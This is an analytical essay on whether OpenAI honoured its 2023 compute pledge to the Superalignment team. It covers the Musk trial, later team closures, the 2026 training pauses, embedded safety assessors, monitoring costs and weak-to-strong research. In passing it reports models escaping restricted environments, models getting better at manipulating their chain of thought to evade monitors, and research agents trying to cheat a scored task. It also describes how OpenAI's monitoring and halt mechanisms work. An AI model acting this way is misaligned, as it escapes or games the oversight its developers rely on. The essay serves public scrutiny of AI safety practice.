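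OpenAI's own response is useful evidence because the company has better records than any of its critics and a strong reason to use them. If the team had received 15% or 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, the company could have discredited Kahn's article by publishing the figure. It has not published one, though it may have wanted to keep its compute budget secret from competitors. It told the senators that the pledge had never been for one team, which is compatible with the team having received 1% or 2%.

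The Superalignment team therefore very likely got far less than a fifth. The exact share and when the shortage started are much less certain.

### The Musk trial

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Altman, Sutskever and Murati testified under oath at the three-week trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026. All three probably knew a good deal about how OpenAI had divided up its chips in 2023.

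The court did not examine the 20% pledge. News coverage of the trial reports no questions to any of them about the pledge and no sworn figure for the team's compute, and the verdict rested on a different issue. McGrew, who could have said what happened to the flex requests, doesn't seem to have testified.

One reason is that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had told the lawyers early on, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*. She wanted them to keep to Musk's claims about OpenAI's charitable mission. When Musk's team asked for permission to raise AI safety on the day Altman testified, she warned them about contempt of court, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) live coverage for The Verge. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also tried to question Altman about the New Yorker article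 with the 1% to 2% figure, which he wanted to use as evidence of Altman's dishonesty, but the judge quickly stopped him, according to Tech Brew.

The limit didn't keep safety out entirely. Rosie Campbell, a former employee, testified on 7 May about her work on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Campbell saw OpenAI focus less on research and more on products. When the company broke up her team, it offered the members other jobs, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. She said it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission "without that kind of work being done".

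Campbell also mentioned the Superalignment team but, as far as the coverage shows, not its budget. The Mendocino Voice reported that she heard at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both teams. OpenAI had already disbanded the Superalignment team that May, so either Campbell or the reporter seems to have confused two events. Her testimony is good evidence that an employee who worked on safety saw the company's priorities change, but it adds little about what happened to the pledged compute.

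During cross-examination, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took huge amounts of computing power, such as OpenAI got through its deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The Superalignment team would have disagreed, since its whole plan was to turn compute into alignment research. OpenAI could also argue that without commercial deals it would have had far fewer GPUs, and a fifth of them would have been much less useful to a safety team.

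*Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, in Axios, reports that Altman similarly said only a for-profit structure could raise the money to develop safe and powerful AI. According to Lopatto and Field, he also testified that in 2023 "it became clear to us we would need a lot more compute", both for research and for the models the public was using. This is the closest the reported testimony came to the team's problem. It confirms that OpenAI was short of chips in the year it made the pledge, but doesn't show how the company decided who got them.

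Murati's testimony was mostly about whether Altman could be trusted. In a video deposition, she said Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports that she also accused him of setting executives against each other, though she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 because she feared the company would fall apart.

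Sutskever confirmed that he wrote a 2023 memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He then backed Altman's return to try to save the company, according to Fortune (2026). Altman testified that he hadn't tried to deceive the board and called himself honest and trustworthy.

All this bears on the pledge only indirectly. A reader who believes Murati and Sutskever has more reason to want proof when Altman says that OpenAI is honouring its commitment. But even if Altman made a false statement about a safety review, that wouldn't show how many GPUs a research team received. Murati also isn't a neutral witness about the GPUs, since Kahn's sources named her as one of the people behind the refusals.

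OpenAI's most direct defence of its safety work came from Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the board's safety and security committee. Kolter told the jury that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit first. When asked about the closure of the Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams, he said other teams were now doing some of their research, Lopatto and Field reported. This somewhat supports the idea that alignment work continued elsewhere. But Kolter joined the board in August 2024, three months after the Superalignment team closed, so he did not see its requests for compute first-hand. The number of safety staff is also weak evidence of how much compute they received, and many of the 200 work on safeguards for current models.

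On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The deadlines for his claims were two to three years, KTVU reports. OpenAI had argued that he knew of and supported its plans for a for-profit arm long before he sued. The jury's verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the case.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether it had kept its pledge about computing power. Even a ruling for Musk might not have addressed the pledge, because both of his claims arose from his donations, which OpenAI's lawyer said had ended by September 2020. He claimed breach of a charitable trust, meaning that donated money was not used for its intended purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had profited unfairly at his expense. Musk said he would appeal.

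## How OpenAI explained the closure and what it has done since

Altman first responded to Leike's criticism by saying that Leike was right and that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Brockman posted a longer reply on behalf of both men the next morning, 18 May 2024. Axios reports that they said the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. Kahn sums up their future approach to safety as much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future models safe. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". In the passages the two articles quote, Altman and Brockman neither disputed Leike's complaint about compute nor mentioned the 20%.

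It is hard to tell whether OpenAI closed the team for this reason or offered it afterwards as a justification. OpenAI said that weeks earlier it had started merging the team into its wider research, but according to Kahn, it told the remaining members only after both leaders had resigned. Both accounts could be true if the resignations sped up a merger that was already under way.

OpenAI's conduct that month also didn't match the description well. Sources told Fortune (2024) that the company gave staff just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which it launched the week the team closed. If OpenAI had wanted rigorous testing to replace long-range research, it would presumably have allowed more time.

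Some observers thought management had cut the team's resources because it believed the team was overestimating the danger. But John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who took over Leike's role, had recently said that AGI might not be far off, which The Decoder saw as evidence against this theory.

### Why safety researchers might do better near the models

The best evidence for OpenAI's approach comes from a safety method that its researchers found while building reasoning models, a more powerful kind of model. These models write out their thinking, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, describes how OpenAI came to use this text for monitoring. He says the first convincing results on reasoning models came in mid-2023, when OpenAI was setting up the Superalignment team. The researchers realised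 that if training rewarded only the outcome and left the reasoning alone, the model would have no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning, so people could look for them there.

This also affected the product. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, because it expected that showing the text would create pressure to train the model to make its reasoning look good. A safety team working only with older models could not have made this discovery, since those models did not reason that way. The team would also have needed a lot of influence to get a product redesigned around the discovery.

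Pachocki thinks this is how alignment usually advances and calls the concrete progress so far "very intertwined with general AI progress". His other example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was both a safety technique and the key to making early AI assistants work.

Testing models in real use can also reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. The model misbehaved in new ways that OpenAI's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests and improve the model's alignment. Altman and Brockman had asked for this feedback loop, and a team without access to the newest models could not have run it.

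Integration might even make it easier to get compute. A researcher who improves a flagship model's safety training presumably uses compute from that model's training budget, so they don't have to apply for GPU time as the Superalignment team did. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models.

Several AI safety experts outside OpenAI also saw merit in the change. They told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of research might have been a mistake from the start, partly because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". A capability researcher may be more willing to listen to a colleague on the same project than to a separate group competing for the same chips.

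Pachocki's examples are weak because both also helped the business. Human feedback made ChatGPT usable, and hiding the chain of thought made the model harder for competitors to copy, which Pachocki acknowledges was a secondary reason for hiding it. Researchers who work alongside product teams will find it easiest to get support for safety work that improves the next model. The Superalignment team was working on a problem that might not arise for years, and a solution might have had no commercial use until then.

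Pachocki also writes in his essay that OpenAI still has no satisfactory theory of generalisation, one of the subjects the team had planned to study. He doubts that anyone will develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. OpenAI's tests suggest that chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less reliable too. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out. Testing current models hasn't solved these problems, though a well-funded Superalignment team might not have solved them either.

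### What a separate team had

Critics of such mergers told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to give safety staff the resources they need and a say in decisions. Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, and gave much the same reason as OpenAI.

A shortage is also easier to see when a team has its own budget. Kahn's sources could say that Superalignment was getting far too little compute because they could compare the team's allocation with the 20%. Once its members moved to other groups, their GPU time became part of those groups' budgets. If alignment research then got less GPU time each quarter, even the people doing it would find that hard to notice, and a manager could make the cuts without ever turning down a request from a safety team.

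A separate team can also have someone senior to argue for it. Sutskever had filled that role for Superalignment, and OpenAI did not find a lasting replacement when it integrated the team. Schulman was senior enough, but he left for Anthropic three months later. The Information wrote that the new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power, which helps safety researchers only as long as he agrees with them.

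In late May 2024, OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations on critical safety decisions for all its projects. Its members were Altman and three other directors, half of the eight-person board. The committee was set up to advise the board, whereas the Superalignment team had done research, so Fortune (2024) overstated the similarity when it wrote that Altman would be leading a group with the same charge as the team he had just dismantled. Kolter now chairs the committee. A board committee could in principle argue for alignment research when the company sets its budgets, but OpenAI hasn't said whether this one does.

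### Two more teams close

OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team in October 2024. The team had advised the company on its own ability to handle AI that equals or surpasses people and on the world's readiness for it, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC DFW, *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. Its leader, Miles Brundage, left the company and said his research would have more impact from outside. OpenAI gave no reason for closing the team, according to heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence*, though a statement carried by TechBullion praised Brundage's plan to do independent policy research.

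The feedback-loop argument doesn't work well for AGI Readiness. Part of this advisory group's job was to judge whether OpenAI was prepared, and some distance from the people building the models helps with that. Brundage said its staff would move to other teams, but none of those teams is obviously responsible for assessing the company as a whole.

OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted from September 2024 until early 2026. Its job was to promote the company's stated mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist. The company called this a "routine reorganisation", according to *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026).

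This closure was less like the end of Superalignment than the team's name suggests. The team's seven members promoted the company's mission, which takes few GPUs, so closing it doesn't show much about how OpenAI funds technical research. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Achiam had left OpenAI by mid-August 2026, which suggests that new roles for former safety leaders may not last. The same article cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a messy reorganisation.

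OpenAI has closed three safety-related teams in under two years and moved the remaining staff to other groups each time. The closures don't mean it did less safety work, because under the integrated approach teams would disappear while their work continued. Outsiders can easily see that a team has closed but can't easily check whether its work continues.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's behaviour in the summer and autumn of 2026 is better evidence of how it treats safety when that requires sacrifices. In July, OpenAI models got out of a restricted test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous models.

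OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it strengthened its security. When it announced this on 18 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run, and many tasks involving Astra had yet to restart. It said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic said it saw no need to pause. OpenAI was therefore willing to lose time while a close competitor carried on, when it could have said nothing and continued to train.

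Before the pause, OpenAI had already promised in its Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). The commitment is voluntary, although the EU's AI Act requires leading labs to have a policy of this kind. OpenAI seems to have kept part of its promise. It stopped a good deal of work before it was certain that Astra had reached the Critical level, but some Astra training continued under the new controls. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), so it isn't clear which standard it was applying.

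The pause does not seem to have slowed OpenAI's research overall. Fortune reports that in mid-August, around the time of the pause, the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since January 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the slowdown.

A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access, and the mechanism for stopping it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. It now trains them without live internet access and can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

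Both pauses count in OpenAI's favour and make it harder to argue that the company will never give up speed for safety. But they are a very different test from the 2023 pledge. An escaped model is an emergency that senior executives must deal with at once, and the company has legal and commercial reasons to prevent another. A pause is also temporary, and researchers can resume their work afterwards.

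By contrast, when a manager gives a long-range research team too few GPUs for a quarter, no outside company complains, and any harm may appear years later. To keep the pledge, OpenAI would have had to make room for the research in about sixteen quarterly budgets in a row, most of them without an incident to remind people why it mattered. A company could respond well to emergencies and still fail to do that.

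Before OpenAI could resume research after the August pause, it had to move the work into more secure computing environments, and it said it was moving safety and alignment work first. This is closer to the Superalignment team's problem because it shows that alignment researchers could get priority for a scarce resource in 2026, at least while the company's attention was on safety. It doesn't show how many GPUs they had after the move.

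### A call to slow down and a record of speeding up

Pachocki published his essay on 6 September, between the two pauses. He wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs agreed on shared safety standards, which he wanted governments, outside auditors or international bodies to enforce. He said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but he believed "broader interventions are required".

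The same day, OpenAI published a report on how much AI was speeding up its own research. Its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Fortune reports that several teams had stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now did much of that work. People still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model. In most of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours of work, a person had stepped in at least once.

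Pachocki said OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because this was the only way to stay at the frontier, but he acknowledged that greatly speeding up the field was probably not the right thing for researchers to do collectively. His strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly was that the world would need them to defend against other dangerous AI.

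His essay is weaker evidence than the pauses because publishing it didn't slow anything down. It may also have suited OpenAI, since rules that apply to every lab would disadvantage it less than acting alone. But a company's head of research rarely says in public that his own field is moving too fast, and the essay gives outsiders a public statement they can hold OpenAI to.

The essay also suggests that OpenAI has kept the Superalignment team's central idea but changed its purpose. Pachocki lists building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, as the first of the company's three priorities. The 2023 team wanted a system specifically for alignment research, whereas the new one is meant to advance AI research in general. How much it helps with alignment will depend on how OpenAI divides the system's time between alignment and other research, just as the earlier team's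 work depended on how OpenAI divided its GPUs.

### Safety cases and outside assessors

In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring labs to write structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and admitted that AI companies could not yet match the rigour of those industries.

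Such a requirement could solve part of the problem that integration creates. If a training run can't continue until someone has shown that it is safe, the people who want the run have a reason to fund the evidence, and safety researchers no longer need a powerful backer to get compute. But the evidence would mostly concern the model in training, so research on much more capable future systems could still get too little compute. So far, OpenAI also writes the rules and judges its own documentation.

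Outside assessors could make that judgment less dependent on OpenAI. On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar promise, Altman said independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later the company published the principles it wanted them to follow, including time to fix problems before publication. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

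Six people from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the methods used to align and control them. Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests over six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI allows. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

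The assessors can see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its staff have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

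The programme also falls short of the recommendations in GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper calls for continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, but Apollo and Transluce have agreed to single stays of a few weeks or months.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, under the White House Accord, without mentioning what Altman had said in September. OpenAI had likewise come to describe the compute pledge in terms that were easier to meet.

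Unlike the Superalignment team, the assessors can say publicly what they did not get. In 2024, people who knew how little compute the team received had to speak anonymously. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing information affects its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can report the refusal. But none of the four published assignments covers how OpenAI divides its compute, so the assessors are unlikely to determine whether OpenAI is keeping the pledge.

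### Is monitoring what OpenAI promised?

OpenAI does not appear to have said how much compute it uses for safety research, either in total or as a share of its compute. In an August 2026 post, it wrote that it was continuing "to invest aggressively in alignment research" but did not give an amount. The closest figure in the post is an estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work being monitored.

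The system behind that figure uses simple detectors to check a model's internal activity at every step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine what the model did and how it reasoned. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If they can't rule out a serious breach within another 30, it expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and for any other use of Astra with tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the extra compute.

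This monitoring probably uses a lot of compute. By Epoch AI's estimates, the pledged amount, a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute, equals about 1.2% of what the company had at the end of 2025. Monitoring would use that much if the work it covers took up 6% of OpenAI's compute. By the end of 2026, the pledged amount will be about 0.3% of the total, and monitoring would match it if the work it covers took up 1.5%. So OpenAI quite possibly already uses more compute for monitoring than the pledge would require for all alignment research.

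If the pledge covers safety work across the company, as OpenAI has said since 2024, monitoring clearly counts and could be enough to fulfil it. If the pledge covers only the problem OpenAI named in 2023, most monitoring probably does not count, because running a monitor on Astra protects people from Astra and not from a future superintelligence.

The distinction is not entirely clean, because Leike's plan also relied on AI systems to check other AI systems, and OpenAI learns something about this approach whenever a monitor catches or misses a problem. But most of the monitoring compute goes to running an existing method. The Superalignment team wanted compute to find methods that would still work on models much smarter than their supervisors. Pachocki's warning that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting less reliable suggests that OpenAI needs such methods more than it did in 2023. Spending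 on monitoring grows automatically as OpenAI trains and uses more powerful models, but spending on the research won't grow unless someone decides to increase it.

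## What the team's research and the departures show

The Superalignment team's papers and its members' later careers are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone's account of the compute budget. They show what kind of research the team could do and who left, but they are much weaker evidence of how many GPUs the team had.

### A small model teaching a large one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues published the team's main paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, in December 2023, five months after the announcement. They wanted to know how people could supervise AI much smarter than themselves. Nobody had such an AI to test, so they used a weak model to stand in for the people and a strong model for the superintelligence.

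They first took a small model and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the correct answers to a task. The small model then labelled a new set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and the researchers fine-tuned a much larger model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on the correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. Their measure, "performance gap recovered", is

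(student − weak teacher) ÷ (perfectly taught model − weak teacher).

If the small model gets 60% of questions right and the perfectly taught large model gets 90%, the large model with the weak teacher recovers half the gap by getting 75%.

A student that copied its teacher, mistakes included, would recover nothing. But a large model has already learned much from its original training, so the labels might only need to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues hoped people could draw out a superintelligence's abilities in the same way without being able to check all of its work.

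The results varied a lot by task. On 22 standard sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was a model at roughly the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reinforce its confidence in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. On chess puzzles, large models learned almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but did better when the researchers trained a series of intermediate-sized models, each taught by the one before. This resembles the team's plan for each automated researcher to align a slightly more capable successor.

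The third task was to predict which of several ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the conversations, without the human ratings, added 10 to 20 percentage points. This task is the closest of the three to real alignment work, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT using models that make such predictions. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research, and they didn't yet recommend using their own methods in practice.

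They also described two ways in which the experiment might be too easy. Future models may be very good at predicting what people will say, so they could copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 had also probably seen people do similar tasks in its training data, whereas nobody can provide examples of superhuman work. In a later version of the paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) tested the second worry with image models whose original training used no labels. These models still recovered roughly 40% to 60% of the gap, so prior exposure to the answers can't explain the whole effect.

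### The same problem in 2025 and 2026

Later research has partly explained why the method works. Several theories reviewed in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) link the student's improvement to how little it copies the teacher's errors. This matches a surprising 2023 result, in which larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller ones did. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that the effect requires the student to have already learned a lot from its original training. Its proof assumes much simpler data and training than real language models have, and its experiments mostly test helpfulness and harmlessness.

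*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) describes a variant in which the weak model writes critiques instead of labels. The weak model only has to suggest a useful improvement, which is easier than solving or judging the whole task. Strong models trained this way got better at following instructions and answering hard science questions.

The highest score came from Anthropic, where Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The AI agents recovered 97% within five more days, for about $18,000. Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both this paper and the 2023 one. They describe the agents as turning "compute into alignment progress", which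 is almost exactly how Leike had described the Superalignment team's strategy.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the humans only tuned old ones. They could also submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, which made it easier to find a method that suited only that test. But their best method also did well on new tasks, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Some agents tried to cheat. On the maths task, one skipped the teacher and told the student to pick whichever answer was most common. The researchers caught these attempts and disqualified them.

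Both models in the main experiment were small, and the student had only about 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the score improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly. But until somebody gets it to work on a large model, the 97% is mainly evidence that AI agents are good at research problems with a clear score.

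### Other papers and the grants

Two more papers by the team appeared in mid-2024, after OpenAI had disbanded it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise code, using bugs that contractors had planted. The model caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, though it also reported more bugs that didn't exist. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained a separate network to break GPT-4's internal activity into 16 million patterns, known as features. One responds to phrases about things being flawed, but many have no clear meaning.

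OpenAI intended to use the code critic. In *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, McAleese and Trębacz wrote that they planned to scale the work up and "put it into practice". According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, there is still no documented case of a leading lab using scalable oversight protocols in production. Labs may be doing so without publishing it.

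The team also helped fund outside researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could get $100,000 to $2 million each, and graduate students could get a $150,000 fellowship, half of it for compute and other research costs. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote that at least half the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation. The grants were useful to their recipients but no substitute for the pledged compute, since even the full $10 million is only about 3% of the cost of running the pledged chips for 2024, at the price Epoch AI assumes.

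### What the papers imply about compute

OpenAI let the team work with its best model. All three papers include experiments on GPT-4 or models built from it, and the weak-to-strong experiments used models whose pretraining compute spanned a factor of ten million. Very few academic groups could have run these experiments.

But most of this work probably used little compute by OpenAI's standards. The weak-to-strong researchers fine-tuned models that the company had already built, which takes far less compute than training new ones. Burns and colleagues said one advantage of the experiment was that other people could repeat it without expensive state-of-the-art models. They also used GPT-4 only as a final test, after they had developed their methods, which is good scientific practice but also saves compute.

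In the code-critic paper, McAleese and colleagues say they used as much ChatGPT data "as the compute budget allowed" to help train the model that scored critiques. This is a small sign of a limit, but every project has a budget, so it doesn't show that theirs was unfair. They also estimated that a model without the special training would need about 30 times as much initial training compute to catch as many bugs. Better training methods can therefore replace a lot of compute, at least on this task.

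Interpretability is the clearest case of research that needed much more compute. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger networks to analyse them. They called one way of checking their explanations "extremely expensive" with GPT-4, so they used a cruder method that needed less compute. Replacing part of GPT-4's internal activity with their 16 million features reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) estimates that a full map of a leading model might take billions or trillions of features.

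The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the compute that would take. The amount of text needed to finish training grew roughly as the 0.65 power of the number of features. If the compute needed to process each word grows in proportion to the number of features, going from 16 million features to one billion would take about 900 times as much compute. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers expected that the amount of text would eventually have to grow faster.

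None of the three papers covers the planned tests on deliberately misaligned models or the automated researcher. Burns and colleagues also listed follow-up work that would probably have needed more compute, such as testing whether their methods still worked when a model was trained hard against them. One of Kahn's sources said that a lack of compute blocked ambitious ideas. All of this work could plausibly have been among them, though some of it may have been scheduled for later.

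The quality of the published papers doesn't establish whether the team had enough compute. A team short of GPUs will choose projects that need fewer of them, and if it chooses well, the papers will still be good. Outsiders never see the experiments it had to drop. A team with plenty of compute might also have started with small experiments, particularly since Leike had expected to use the most compute in the later years.

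The Anthropic study is weak evidence that the team didn't need a huge budget. It cost $18,000, which would pay for less than half an hour on all the pledged chips, but its agents ran on a far more capable model than anyone had in 2023, and its results didn't carry over to a commercial model. Finding out why will probably take more experiments on large models, the work for which a research team most needs the company's GPUs.

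### Who left and where they went

The best-known count of departures comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people had worked on AGI safety and that only about 16 of them remained in late August. These figures are his own estimate, made four months after he left, though he still had friends doing safety work there. In the statement Goldman quotes, a company spokesperson defended OpenAI's safety record but didn't dispute the number.

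The 30 people Kokotajlo referred to overlapped with the Superalignment team, which had about 25 members when it closed, but the two groups were not the same. Kokotajlo worked in governance, and Kahn had already reported in May that at least six safety researchers from different teams had left, besides Sutskever and Leike. Adding the two groups' losses together would count some people twice.

Goldman names eight people who left, in addition to Sutskever and Leike. Three of them, Kirchner, Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu, co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, whose later version lists all twelve authors as members of the Superalignment team. Counting Sutskever and Leike, who led the team, at least five of the twelve had left by late August 2024. William Saunders, who had worked on the grant programme, had also resigned by that September.

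The other five people Goldman names are Jonathan Uesato, Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Todor Markov and John Schulman. None of them co-wrote any of the team's three papers, so the papers aren't evidence that they were Superalignment staff. But not everyone on a team writes papers, and some of the five had close ties to the team. Bills had worked with Leike on explaining GPT-2's neurons, and Schulman took over Leike's role after the team closed.

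At least four of these people went to Anthropic: Leike, Schulman, Markov and, judging by the 2026 study, Kirchner. Sutskever founded a new AI company. Other researchers stayed at OpenAI but changed roles. Pavel Izmailov, who also co-wrote the weak-to-strong paper, had moved from Superalignment to reasoning research by the time OpenAI advertised a talk about the paper. Kokotajlo told Goldman that some former Superalignment staff had joined teams where they could work on similar projects.

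Leike and Kirchner went back to the same research problem at a competitor, so they evidently still thought it was worth working on. That fits the claim that OpenAI had become a bad place to do this research, but they may have left for reasons other than a lack of compute, such as distrust of management, a wish to follow a colleague or a better offer. Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up" as the company focused more on products, but admitted that he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Goldman's article doesn't say how many other OpenAI researchers left in the same period, so it isn't clear how unusual the losses were.

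### Counting safety publications

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) estimates the share of the labs' research that is about safety, using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog between 2016 and 2025, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021 and 233 papers that Google DeepMind had listed since 2023. The author gave the titles to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated how likely each publication was to be about safety, capabilities or something else. The author then classified each publication as safety research or not, and fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time.

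OpenAI came out "comparatively much better than it is credited for", and its share was rising, though the text doesn't give a percentage. Anthropic's share had clearly fallen, and the author suggested that people who judged the two companies only by their recent output might rank them equally.

Commenters soon found problems with this comparison. One pointed out that it left out Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research, and the author agreed to add the blog in a new version. Anthropic's safety share was therefore too low, and some of the apparent decline may have come from where the company posted its work. Another commenter noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller.

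The second commenter also raised a more basic problem, which affects the result for OpenAI. Labs rarely publish research that would help competitors build better models. Suppose a lab has 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes eight of each. Half of its publications are then about safety, although safety is only a tenth of its work. If it becomes more secretive and publishes only two capability projects, the safety share rises to 80% even though the research hasn't changed. OpenAI's rising safety share could mean that it did more safety research, or that it published less of everything else.

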